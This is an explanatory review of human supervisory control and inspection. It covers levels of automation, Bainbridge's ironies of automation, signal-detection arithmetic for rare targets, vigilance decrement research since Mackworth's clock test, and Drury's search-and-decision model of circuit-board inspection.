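# Human supervisory control of automated search and decision systems: monitoring, attention and trust

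## What people do when a machine searches and decides

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and intermittently corrects it while it carries out a task. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and operators of power stations and chemical plants supervise automatic controllers. The practice has since spread to search tasks, in which software searches X-rays of luggage for explosives or mammograms for tumours and a person deals with the results. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have studied since the 1940s how watching and checking affect a person's attention, awareness of the situation and trust in the machine.

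A diver who inspects an undersea pipeline swims from weld to weld, searching for marks that might be cracks and deciding whether each one is. The diver sees every weld and stays in practice by doing this all day. If the company buys an unmanned vehicle that follows the pipe, photographs each weld and runs software over the photographs, the inspector moves to a ship on the surface and looks at the pictures the software has marked.

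The inspector is safer now and gets through far more pipe, but sees only the small share of welds that the software selects. If the software misses a crack, the inspector won't see it without also asking for the unmarked pictures. New errors are possible, such as dismissing a correct alarm or failing to notice that the alarms have stopped because silt has covered the lens. Someone now also has to set the route and choose how suspicious a mark must be before the software reports it. Search and decision can be divided between person and machine in other ways, and experimenters later compared several of these "operating modes" in circuit-board inspection.

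### Supervisory control and its five roles

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define supervisory control, which he and a colleague, Ferrell, had described by 1967. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the supervisor. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, gave the term both a strict and a broad meaning.

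In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer "closes a control loop" through its own sensors and effectors. It measures the effects of its actions and corrects them without human input, as when an underwater vehicle holds its distance from a pipe against a current. In the broad sense, the computer only has to transform information on its way to or from the person, such as by merging sonar readings into one picture or turning the command "next weld" into thruster settings without any feedback. A program that marks suspicious X-rays but moves nothing meets only the broad definition. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the supervisor may be unable to tell the two situations apart, because everything the supervisor sees or does passes through the computer.

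People have gradually moved from doing tasks directly to supervising machines that do them. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes six stages. In the first, a person handles the physical task directly. In the second, the person works through displays and controls. In the third, a computer improves the displays and carries out commands. In the fourth, the computer answers the operator's questions and runs the process by itself for short periods. In the fifth, its functions split between two machines, one beside the person for planning and monitoring, and one at the remote site for speed and reliability. In the sixth, one person supervises many processes, each with its own computer, and attention becomes scarce because nobody can follow all of them at once.

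The supervisor's own work, in Sheridan and Hennessy's account, is a cycle of five roles:

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. The inspector chooses a stretch of pipe and decides how small a crack matters.
- Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, is putting the plan into a form the computer can execute, such as a route and a threshold for reporting marks.
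- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments while it continues.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic operation, to end a task, deal with a fault or take manual control.
- Learning is drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

The delay between roles varies. Monitoring and adjusting follow one another with little or no delay. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the plans only after a long one. Some of Sheridan's other lists have six entries. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) treats discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step, and Sheridan's *Automation* separates the diagnosis of problems from monitoring. The extra step is useful for search tasks because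 an inspector can watch the screen carefully for hours and still not discover that the software is missing a certain kind of crack.

People spend most of their time monitoring, the role for which they are in some ways least suited, since detection tends to worsen as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). They rarely have to intervene, but the need is often urgent when they do. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the emergency systems in extreme conditions, while the operators had to take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures by themselves. The experts at the workshop thought people were far better than computers at handling non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the criteria for such cases. They also recognized that trust would affect how people divided their effort, since an operator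 who distrusts the system spends extra time checking it and at some point prefers to do the job alone.

### Levels and stages of automation

Between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to a machine there are many intermediate arrangements, and the best-known list of them came out of work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles for search, object recovery and manipulation. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so the practical matter was how much of each decision to hand over. In paraphrase, their ten levels are:

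1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
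7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer does the whole job if its program determines that the job needs doing, and reports on the same terms as at level 9.

Suppose the pipeline software can order a repair. At level 5, nothing happens until the inspector agrees. At level 6, the repair goes ahead unless the inspector objects. This is a large difference in practice, because the repair then goes ahead even if the inspector is absent or distracted. At level 8 and above, an inspector who does not ask may never learn that a repair took place.

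The list's weakness is that it treats a job as one decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages, each with its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. On the pipeline, the vehicle takes the photographs (information acquisition), the software estimates how likely each mark is to be a crack (information analysis), a person or machine decides that the weld must be repaired (decision and action selection), and a repair crew or robot goes out (action implementation). A company could automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the third to the inspector. In inspection research, "search" covers roughly the first two stages and "decision" the third.

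Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their primary test of a design was its effect on human performance, and their secondary tests included the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Critics have made much the same point against the scales themselves, because a level records who does what but not what each party needs from the other to do it. Two inspectors can both work at level 5 even if one sees the photograph, the software's reasons and the neighbouring welds, while the other sees only a weld number and an "approve" button. Only the first has enough information to refuse sensibly. The levels also don't record what the software needs from the inspector, who may have to notice that the water has turned cloudy.

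In a reply to a commentary by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They called the resulting discrepancy between prediction and observation frustrating, and wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting performance from a level number, though the levels remain useful as vocabulary.

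The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to a more basic assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recounts that in 2020 he put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should often pursue a high degree of both. The pipeline vehicle could steer and photograph automatically while the inspector could still stop it, send it back for a closer picture or change its threshold at any moment. On this view, a design can fail by having too much of either and too little of the other. The position is attractive, but it depends on the inspector still being able to use the controls when they are needed, and there was already a well-known argument that automation would erode that ability.

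### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. Designers also make errors, and Bainbridge thought these were a major source of operating problems, though she noted that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Her more important point is that the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which nobody selected to make a sensible job. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced if it is not.

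Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a novice again, and will have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own control actions. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency increases their workload.

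Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall more easily what they recall often, and they develop an understanding of a process by applying it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator in control also keeps a mental picture of the plant's current state, made up of predictions and decisions about what to do next. Building this picture takes time, and manual operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do it. Someone who has to step in at once must therefore act with little knowledge of the plant's current state.

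Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on to watch an automated system and raise the alarm, because people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it well after it has worked reliably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

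Companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer will make them too quickly, and using too many factors, for anyone to follow in real time. Operators can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear how reliable their verdict on the results is. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an impossible task and described the paradox that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

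Her remedies came with further ironies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should fail obviously, yet a good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until it is beyond control. If a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically inefficient. Adding artificial computer failures to keep people alert would destroy their trust. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

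Bainbridge's argument is well reasoned, but the evidence for it is uneven. Her claims about attention and skilled control rested on published studies, while her claim about later generations was only a worry. She also accepted that automation can improve performance, citing work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better with manual control of a single loop but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument fits some searches less closely than it fits a chemical plant. A photograph of a weld does not change while the inspector thinks about it, so the lack of a running picture matters less. The loss of practice and the tedium still apply in full. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer," applying the same reasoning to people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves.

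Search also differs from process control in the work needed to check the machine's output. An inspector can check an alarm by looking at the marked spot, which may take seconds, but has to repeat the search to check that the machine was right when it marked nothing. The amount of each kind of checking, and how often it will find anything, can be calculated.

### Signal detection and rare targets

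The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and sonar in the Second World War. The hit rate is the share of items with a target that the inspector or machine reports as having one. The false alarm rate is the share of items without a target that the inspector or machine reports as having one. If the pipeline software reports 90% of cracked welds and 5% of sound ones as cracked, its hit rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

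The theory treats each weld as producing some amount of evidence for a crack. Sound welds vary, because of scratches, shadows and weed, and so do cracked ones, so the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for cracked welds further to the right. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, one calculates it by subtracting the z-transform of the false alarm rate from that of the hit rate, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

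d' = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.28 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.93 (from unrounded values)

That is a good detector; at a d' of zero the curves would coincide and the alarms would be useless. The criterion is the amount of evidence required before the detector reports a crack, and an engineer can move it without changing the detector's sensitivity. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, and a laxer one raises both.

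The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, depends on both figures and on prevalence, the share of all items that contain a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, so 1 in 1,000 is a realistic order of magnitude. At that prevalence, 100 of 100,000 welds are cracked and 99,900 are sound. The software reports 90 of the cracked welds and 4,995 of the sound ones, a total of 5,085 alarms. Its PPV is 90 divided by 5,085, or about 1.8%. If half of all welds were cracked, the same software would have a PPV of about 95%.

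Whether the software is badly set depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the criterion that maximises the proportion of correct answers, which is the right aim if a missed crack and a false alarm are equally serious. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, this criterion equals the natural logarithm of the odds against a target, divided by d'. Here that is ln(999)/2.93, or about 2.36 standard deviations. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 999, meaning that the evidence should be 999 times as probable from a cracked weld as from a sound one before anyone reports a crack. The software's actual setting corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. The expected results for 100,000 welds, assuming two equal bell curves, are as follows.

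| | Present setting (ratio 1.7) | Setting for most correct answers (ratio 999) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cracked welds reported, of 100 | 90 | 18.5 |
| Sound welds reported, of 99,900 | 4,995 | 6.6 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.8% | 74% |
| Total errors | 5,005 | 88 |

The stricter setting makes far fewer errors but misses more than four-fifths of the cracks. Software that never reported anything would make only 100 errors, and so be 99.9% accurate. Neither would be suitable for guarding a pipeline, because missing a crack is much worse than having to look at a photograph again. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal likelihood ratio falls to 999 divided by *k*, and the present setting is optimal when *k* is about 590. Such a ratio may be reasonable for bombs and tumours. A good detector with a sensible criterion can therefore produce a large number of false alarms.

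In the example, the inspector who checks the alarms sees about 55 false ones for every true one. An inspector who dismissed them all would be right 98% of the time but would miss every crack the software had found. An alarm raises the chance of a crack eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%, but the inspector is still searching for rare targets and needs strong evidence from the picture itself to overcome odds of 55 to 1. That evidence may not be fully independent of the alarm, because a scratch that looks enough like a crack to trigger the software may well fool the inspector too.

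Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that even a system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the automated advice. It also cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a person and a machine together may outperform the person alone only when the machine's false alarm rate is relatively low. The best criterion for the machine alone may therefore be too lax when a person works with it. Better hardware would not easily solve the problem either. To make half of the pipeline alarms correct at the same hit rate, engineers would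 have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound welds to about 0.09%.

The software raised no alarm about the other 94,915 welds. Ten of them are cracked, or about one in 9,500. Researchers call leaving these welds alone reliance, as distinct from compliance, which is acting on an alarm. Reliance is nearly always correct here. To find the ten cracks, an inspector would have to go through all the unmarked photographs, at a prevalence roughly a tenth of the one the diver faced.

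## The Mackworth clock test: watching for rare signals

An inspector who did go through all the unmarked photographs would spend hours looking for something that almost never appears. British radar observers had a similar job in the Second World War. On long air patrols over the Bay of Biscay, they watched their screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines, and they missed more blips as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on tank crews, describes the observers as extensively trained and obviously motivated, so lack of training or effort did not seem to be the cause. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the request to 1943.

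### The clock and the two-hour watch

Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and reproduced the essentials in a laboratory. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one every second, and the participant had to report its occasional double jumps. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. Only about one movement in 100 to 150 was therefore a signal.

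The longest watches lasted two hours. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, so people who had watched for two hours did only a little worse than people who had watched for one. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss was small, rapid and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He also complained that researchers averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the fastest part of the decline. Some newer tasks produce a decrement much sooner. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend one in which people watch a stream of images and report any that stays on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Their detection rate drops within three minutes.

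Mackworth also varied the conditions. When participants took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, their performance recovered fully. Another group performed worse overall because they were also waiting for instructions by telephone, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals there, but the warning did not affect their performance.

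Shalev's conclusion that maintaining performance over long periods "is beyond human capacity" seems too strong given the telephone result. People who improved as soon as someone called them could presumably still see a double jump a minute earlier, but for some reason were failing to report it.

### A stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity

In signal detection theory, hits can fall during a watch because the observer's criterion for reporting a signal has become stricter or because their sensitivity (d') has dropped. Only a stricter criterion would also reduce false alarms, so the false alarm rate should show which has happened. But people watching for rare, clear signals make very few false alarms, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

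Suppose an observer initially reports 85% of double jumps and wrongly reports one ordinary step in 1,000. The starting d' is z(0.85) − z(0.001), or 4.13. Hits then fall to 75%. If only the criterion has moved, d' is still 4.13 and the false alarm rate must have dropped to about 0.03%. If the false alarm rate is still 0.1%, d' has fallen to 3.76. Over the 1,800 steps of a half-hour watch, we would expect about 0.5 false alarms in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so an experimenter has to distinguish the two explanations by a difference of roughly one button press per person.

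Early researchers disagreed about whether the decrement came from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity (d'). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to two 1963 papers. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, although hits did not decline in their experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused, and they found a drop in d'. J. Mackworth later compared the continuous clock with the jumping one that Norman Mackworth had used, and found a loss of sensitivity only with the continuous one. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets had reviewed several dozen studies and reported that the criterion almost always became stricter, while d' usually held steady. When d' fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

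One explanation for the shift in criterion is that experimenters typically gave people a short practice session in which signals were much more frequent than in the watch itself. People would then begin the watch expecting many signals and gradually learn that there were few. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. People at first reported more signals than there were, then brought their reports into line with the true rate. As with the pipeline software, the setting that gives the most correct answers is a poor one for a submarine hunter, for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm. If people adjust in this way, part of the classic decrement may come from how experimenters trained them.

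Raja Parasuraman, who later helped develop the four-stage model of automation, argued in 1979 that sensitivity itself falls only when a high event rate is combined with a load on memory. The event rate counts everything the observer has to check, including non-signals. There is a load on memory when the observer must compare each event with a remembered standard, for example to judge whether a tone is slightly louder than usual. There is no such load when everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when listening for a tone inside a burst of noise. Parasuraman gave people both kinds of listening task, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute, for three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, which indicates that people adopted a stricter criterion in each. Sensitivity fell only when they had to compare sounds from memory at the faster rate. An inspector who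 pages quickly through photographs, comparing each with a remembered idea of a good weld, would meet both conditions.

Later evidence only partly supported Parasuraman's rule. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks than it predicts, with an average effect size of 0.71. The largest average, 0.91, was for slow sensory tasks with no memory load, where the rule predicts no loss, but this average was based on only seven conditions.

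Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses in sensitivity were artefacts. If an observer already makes almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits, so the calculated d' falls. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. When Thomson and colleagues calculated sensitivity from all the words, it seemed to decline. When they used only the targets and the similar words, the decline disappeared and only the change in criterion remained.

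Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but don't think it justifies rejecting sensitivity losses altogether. The 1963 experiments with the continuous clock support their view. Most of those conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and d' also fell when participants had to choose between alternatives, a procedure that makes the criterion irrelevant.

### Lapses of attention

Both explanations assume that the observer is looking. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett pointed out that people also decide whether to attend to the display, and that someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams will produce neither hits nor false alarms while they do so. It is difficult to distinguish these lapses from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity using the usual hit and false-alarm rates.

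McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated three causes of the decrement. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported one at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its maximum, because an inattentive person misses even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes between the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults.

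The evidence for lapses and a stricter criterion has held up better than the evidence for lower sensitivity. In an online replication, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (*A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, 2021) found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence of reduced sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (*Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, 2023) found a similar result in a preregistered replication. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, 2022) reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that people in McCarley and Yamani's task had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it had become less exact while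 their perception had not. If so, at least half of Parasuraman's rule would still hold.

The changes can also partly cancel out. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit readings at a time, for 1.5 seconds, and asked whether the numbers came from a "signal" set with a different average. By the last four minutes, people lapsed more often and, when they did, were less inclined to guess that there was a signal. But their estimates of the average had become more precise, and their overall performance changed little.

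The reason people miss signals affects which remedy the designer of a monitoring job should choose. Feedback on misses may correct a criterion that has become too strict, and a reference picture beside each photograph would relieve the inspector's memory, but neither will help much if the inspector has stopped looking.

### Exhaustion, boredom and the wandering mind

Researchers disagree about why attention fails. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of processing capacity. They pointed to the high workload and stress that people report after a watch, and to measurements showing that blood flow in the brain declines along with performance. On this view, a watcher who seems idle gets tired because continuous observation never lets the supply recover. The full recovery of Mackworth's participants after a half-hour break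 fits this explanation. So does work by Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, who interrupted a visual watch with either complete rest or a different vigilance task and concluded that rest helped more. If monotony were the whole problem, the change of task should have helped about as much.

The main alternative explanation is that attentional capacity stays constant but people lose control of where they direct it. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that attention drifts from a dull task to unrelated thoughts, sometimes by choice. Gyles and colleagues note that several studies have found that these lapses become more common with time on task and are associated with worse performance. This account also makes the effect of Mackworth's telephone call easier to explain, because a few words of encouragement can redirect attention to the task but cannot restore depleted capacity.

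Giving people extra work is another way to test whether watching exhausts or bores them, because more work should make exhaustion worse but may relieve boredom. The results are mixed. In its report on 1954–60, the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, described an experiment in which people missed fewer signals when they had an additional job. Yet waiting for a telephone call made Mackworth's participants miss more. In experiments by Warm and colleagues in 1984, people detected fewer signals over time when they applied a simple rule to pairs of digits, but more over time when the rule was complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce that improvement.

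*A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison and colleagues, 2022) found that older adults sustained their attention for longer than younger adults. A simple exhaustion theory doesn't easily explain this, because attention and the ability to suppress distractions tend to decline with age, so older people might be expected to tire sooner. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which jumping spiders responded less and less over time, in a pattern strikingly like the human one, and in which caffeine reduced the decline. A drop in general alertness seems a more likely cause in spiders than mind-wandering, and it probably contributes in people too.

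The two main theories are hard to tell apart, partly because both predict more lapses, since an exhausted person and a bored one will both stop looking. Researchers also tend to infer how much capacity remains from the performance they want to explain. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly right and that several mechanisms often operate at once, to degrees that vary with the situation. This seems right, but it doesn't help much to predict how a particular person will do on a particular watch.

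### Laboratory watches and real ones

Sceptics can object that these findings reflect laboratory conditions more than real jobs. Most participants had little practice and little at stake, and the experimenters had reduced the task to watching for a single dull signal. Teichner, who called the decrement "more presumed than established", found that almost none of the 37 studies properly recorded how well people detected the signal before the watch began. He also noted that complex tasks seemed less prone to a decrement than simple ones. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* describes the program of Adams and colleagues, who used complex displays with letters and numbers. A signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, and people showed little or no decrement over several hours. Skill may also protect against a decrement. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that after several hundred practice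 trials, detection that had become automatic stayed stable throughout a watch.

Attempts to measure the decrement better have made the tasks even less realistic. To get usable values of d', researchers have to provoke false alarms or ask for a confidence rating after every event, and radar observers do not work under such conditions. Jerison objected at a 1976 symposium that deliberately raising the false alarm rate might remove what made the clock test suitable for studying sustained attention.

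One good reply is that Mackworth was trying to explain failures outside the laboratory, by trained crews on operations where missing a submarine could lead to the loss of ships. Another is that the absence of a decrement does not mean that people are watching well. In Adams's experiments they performed steadily for hours, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that the level of performance "was far from perfect". An employer who looked only for deterioration during a shift would not notice that people had been missing signals since the start.

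Automation can also make a varied job more like the clock test. Driving by hand requires constant small actions, each with a visible result, but the driver of a partly automated car has to watch for the rare event that the car cannot handle. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people in a simulated automated car monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, much as people do after traditional vigilance experiments.

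*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) attributes vigilance decrements in such cars to underload, a state in which the road is monotonous and the driver has very little to do. Those ratings are compatible with this explanation, since it can take a lot of effort to keep attending to something that demands almost nothing.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which most drivers responded early to hazards when they were driving themselves. When they supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed, they tended to react later, once the hazard had developed. This difference between roles does not in itself show a decline over time. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024) does report changes over time, within drives of only ten minutes. It also notes that the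 same changes might take longer to appear in a real car, because a simulator is less realistic and engaging than the road.

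## Circuit-board inspection: dividing search and decision between person and machine

A person inspecting a printed circuit board has to search for defects, because a missing component or a bad solder joint could be anywhere on the board, whereas Mackworth's participants always knew where the next signal would appear. The inspector can miss a defect by never looking at the right spot, or by looking at it and judging it acceptable. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at the University at Buffalo, based a model of inspection on the difference between these two kinds of error, and other researchers later used it to decide which parts of the work to give to a computer.

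### Drury's model of search and decision

Drury tested the model on flat glass in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). In one experiment, inspectors searched sheets of glass for known defects. In another, they only decided whether a small dot in front of them was above or below the required standard. Drury then used the two sets of results to predict how well inspectors would do in the factory, where they had to do both.

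The search part of the model depends on eye movements. The eyes stop about three times a second, and at each stop the inspector can detect a defect only within a small area around the line of sight, the "visual lobe". Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), give the probability of finding a single defect within a time *t* as:

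p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T), where T = t₀A/(ab)

*T* is the mean search time, t₀ the length of one stop, *A* the area of the board, *a* the area of the lobe, and *b* the chance of detecting a defect that falls inside the lobe. The formula assumes that people search at random, so they are as likely to look next at a spot they have already checked as at any other. Drury and Watson report that the eye movements of circuit-board inspectors appear random, while those of aircraft inspectors are partly systematic.

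Suppose the board measures 300 square centimetres, the lobe covers 10, the inspector detects half of the defects inside it, and each look lasts a third of a second. The mean search time is 20 seconds. The inspector finds 63% of defects within 20 seconds, 86% within 40 and 95% within 60. The last 20 seconds add only 9 percentage points because more and more looks land on places the inspector has already checked. A perfectly systematic inspector would cover the whole board in 10 seconds and find 50% of defects in that time, against 39% for random search.

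Since most boards have no defect, inspectors also have to decide when to give up. Drury and Watson treat this as an economic problem. If finding a defect is worth *V*, the inspector's time costs *k* per second and the prevalence is *q*, the expected value of searching for *t* seconds is Vq(1 − exp(−t/T)) − kt. This is greatest at:

t* = T ln(Vq/kT)

If a defect found is worth $20, time costs one cent a second and one board in ten is defective, the inspector should stop after 46 seconds, when the chance of having found any defect is 90%. If only one board in fifty is defective, the best stopping time falls to 14 seconds and the chance to 50%. At one in a hundred, it isn't worth looking. Low prevalence can thus cause misses without any change in the inspector's criterion, because it pays to stop sooner.

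People seem to behave roughly as the stopping model predicts. Kee's *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models* (2017) describes an experiment by Drury and Chi in which ten people inspected circuit boards for one or two faults under different defect rates and payoffs. The results supported the model. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, notes that some modern factories expect only about one defect in a million items. Human detection is ineffective at that rate, so engineers look for drift in the manufacturing process instead.

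Once the inspector has found a possible defect, the decision follows signal detection theory, with its own d' and criterion. The overall hit rate is the chance of finding a defect multiplied by the chance of rejecting it once found. An inspector who searches for 40 seconds and rejects 90% of the defects they find will catch 78% of all defects. Searching for longer brings the figure closer to 90% but never above it. A plot of hit rate against search time therefore rises at a rate set by search and flattens at a level set by decision.

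Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, fitted such curves to the response times of 416 airport screeners, each of whom judged 40 X-ray images of bags. On average, the curves explained about 80% of the variation for both hits and false alarms. This is a good fit, but many processes could produce a curve that rises and levels off, and they did not record eye movements to check when screeners were searching. They preferred to call the rest of the response time "non-search time" because it includes more than the decision.

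Search seems to be the weaker part of human inspection. In the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), twelve experienced airline inspectors each spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. For most of them, performance depended more on search than on decision. The crack length at which an inspector could detect 90% of cracks ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches for eleven of them, but was 0.91 inches for the twelfth.

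Inspectors can also have trouble when they must search and decide in the same task. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people did both. They correctly adjusted their criterion to the defect rate and the payoffs, but often fell back on simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan or rejecting every possible defect they found. This suggests that a computer that took over some of the search could also help the inspector decide, because the inspector would have less to manage.

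### The simulator and its operating modes

By the early 2000s, factories were increasingly using machines to inspect every item, whereas human inspectors had checked only samples. Steven Jiang, Anand Gramopadhye and colleagues at Clemson University wanted to know how designers should divide this work between people and machines. *A visual inspection simulator for hybrid environments* (Jiang, Bingham and colleagues, 2002) describes the program they built to study this. It uses a library of circuit-board images and runs in three modes. In the human mode, the person searches the board and decides whether to reject it. In the automated mode, the computer does both and the person supervises. In the hybrid mode, the person and computer divide or share the two functions.

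See and colleagues describe the supervisor of an automated inspection system as monitoring whether the system still works and perhaps spot-checking its accuracy, without taking an active part in the inspection. They warn that this role may make the vigilance decrement worse.

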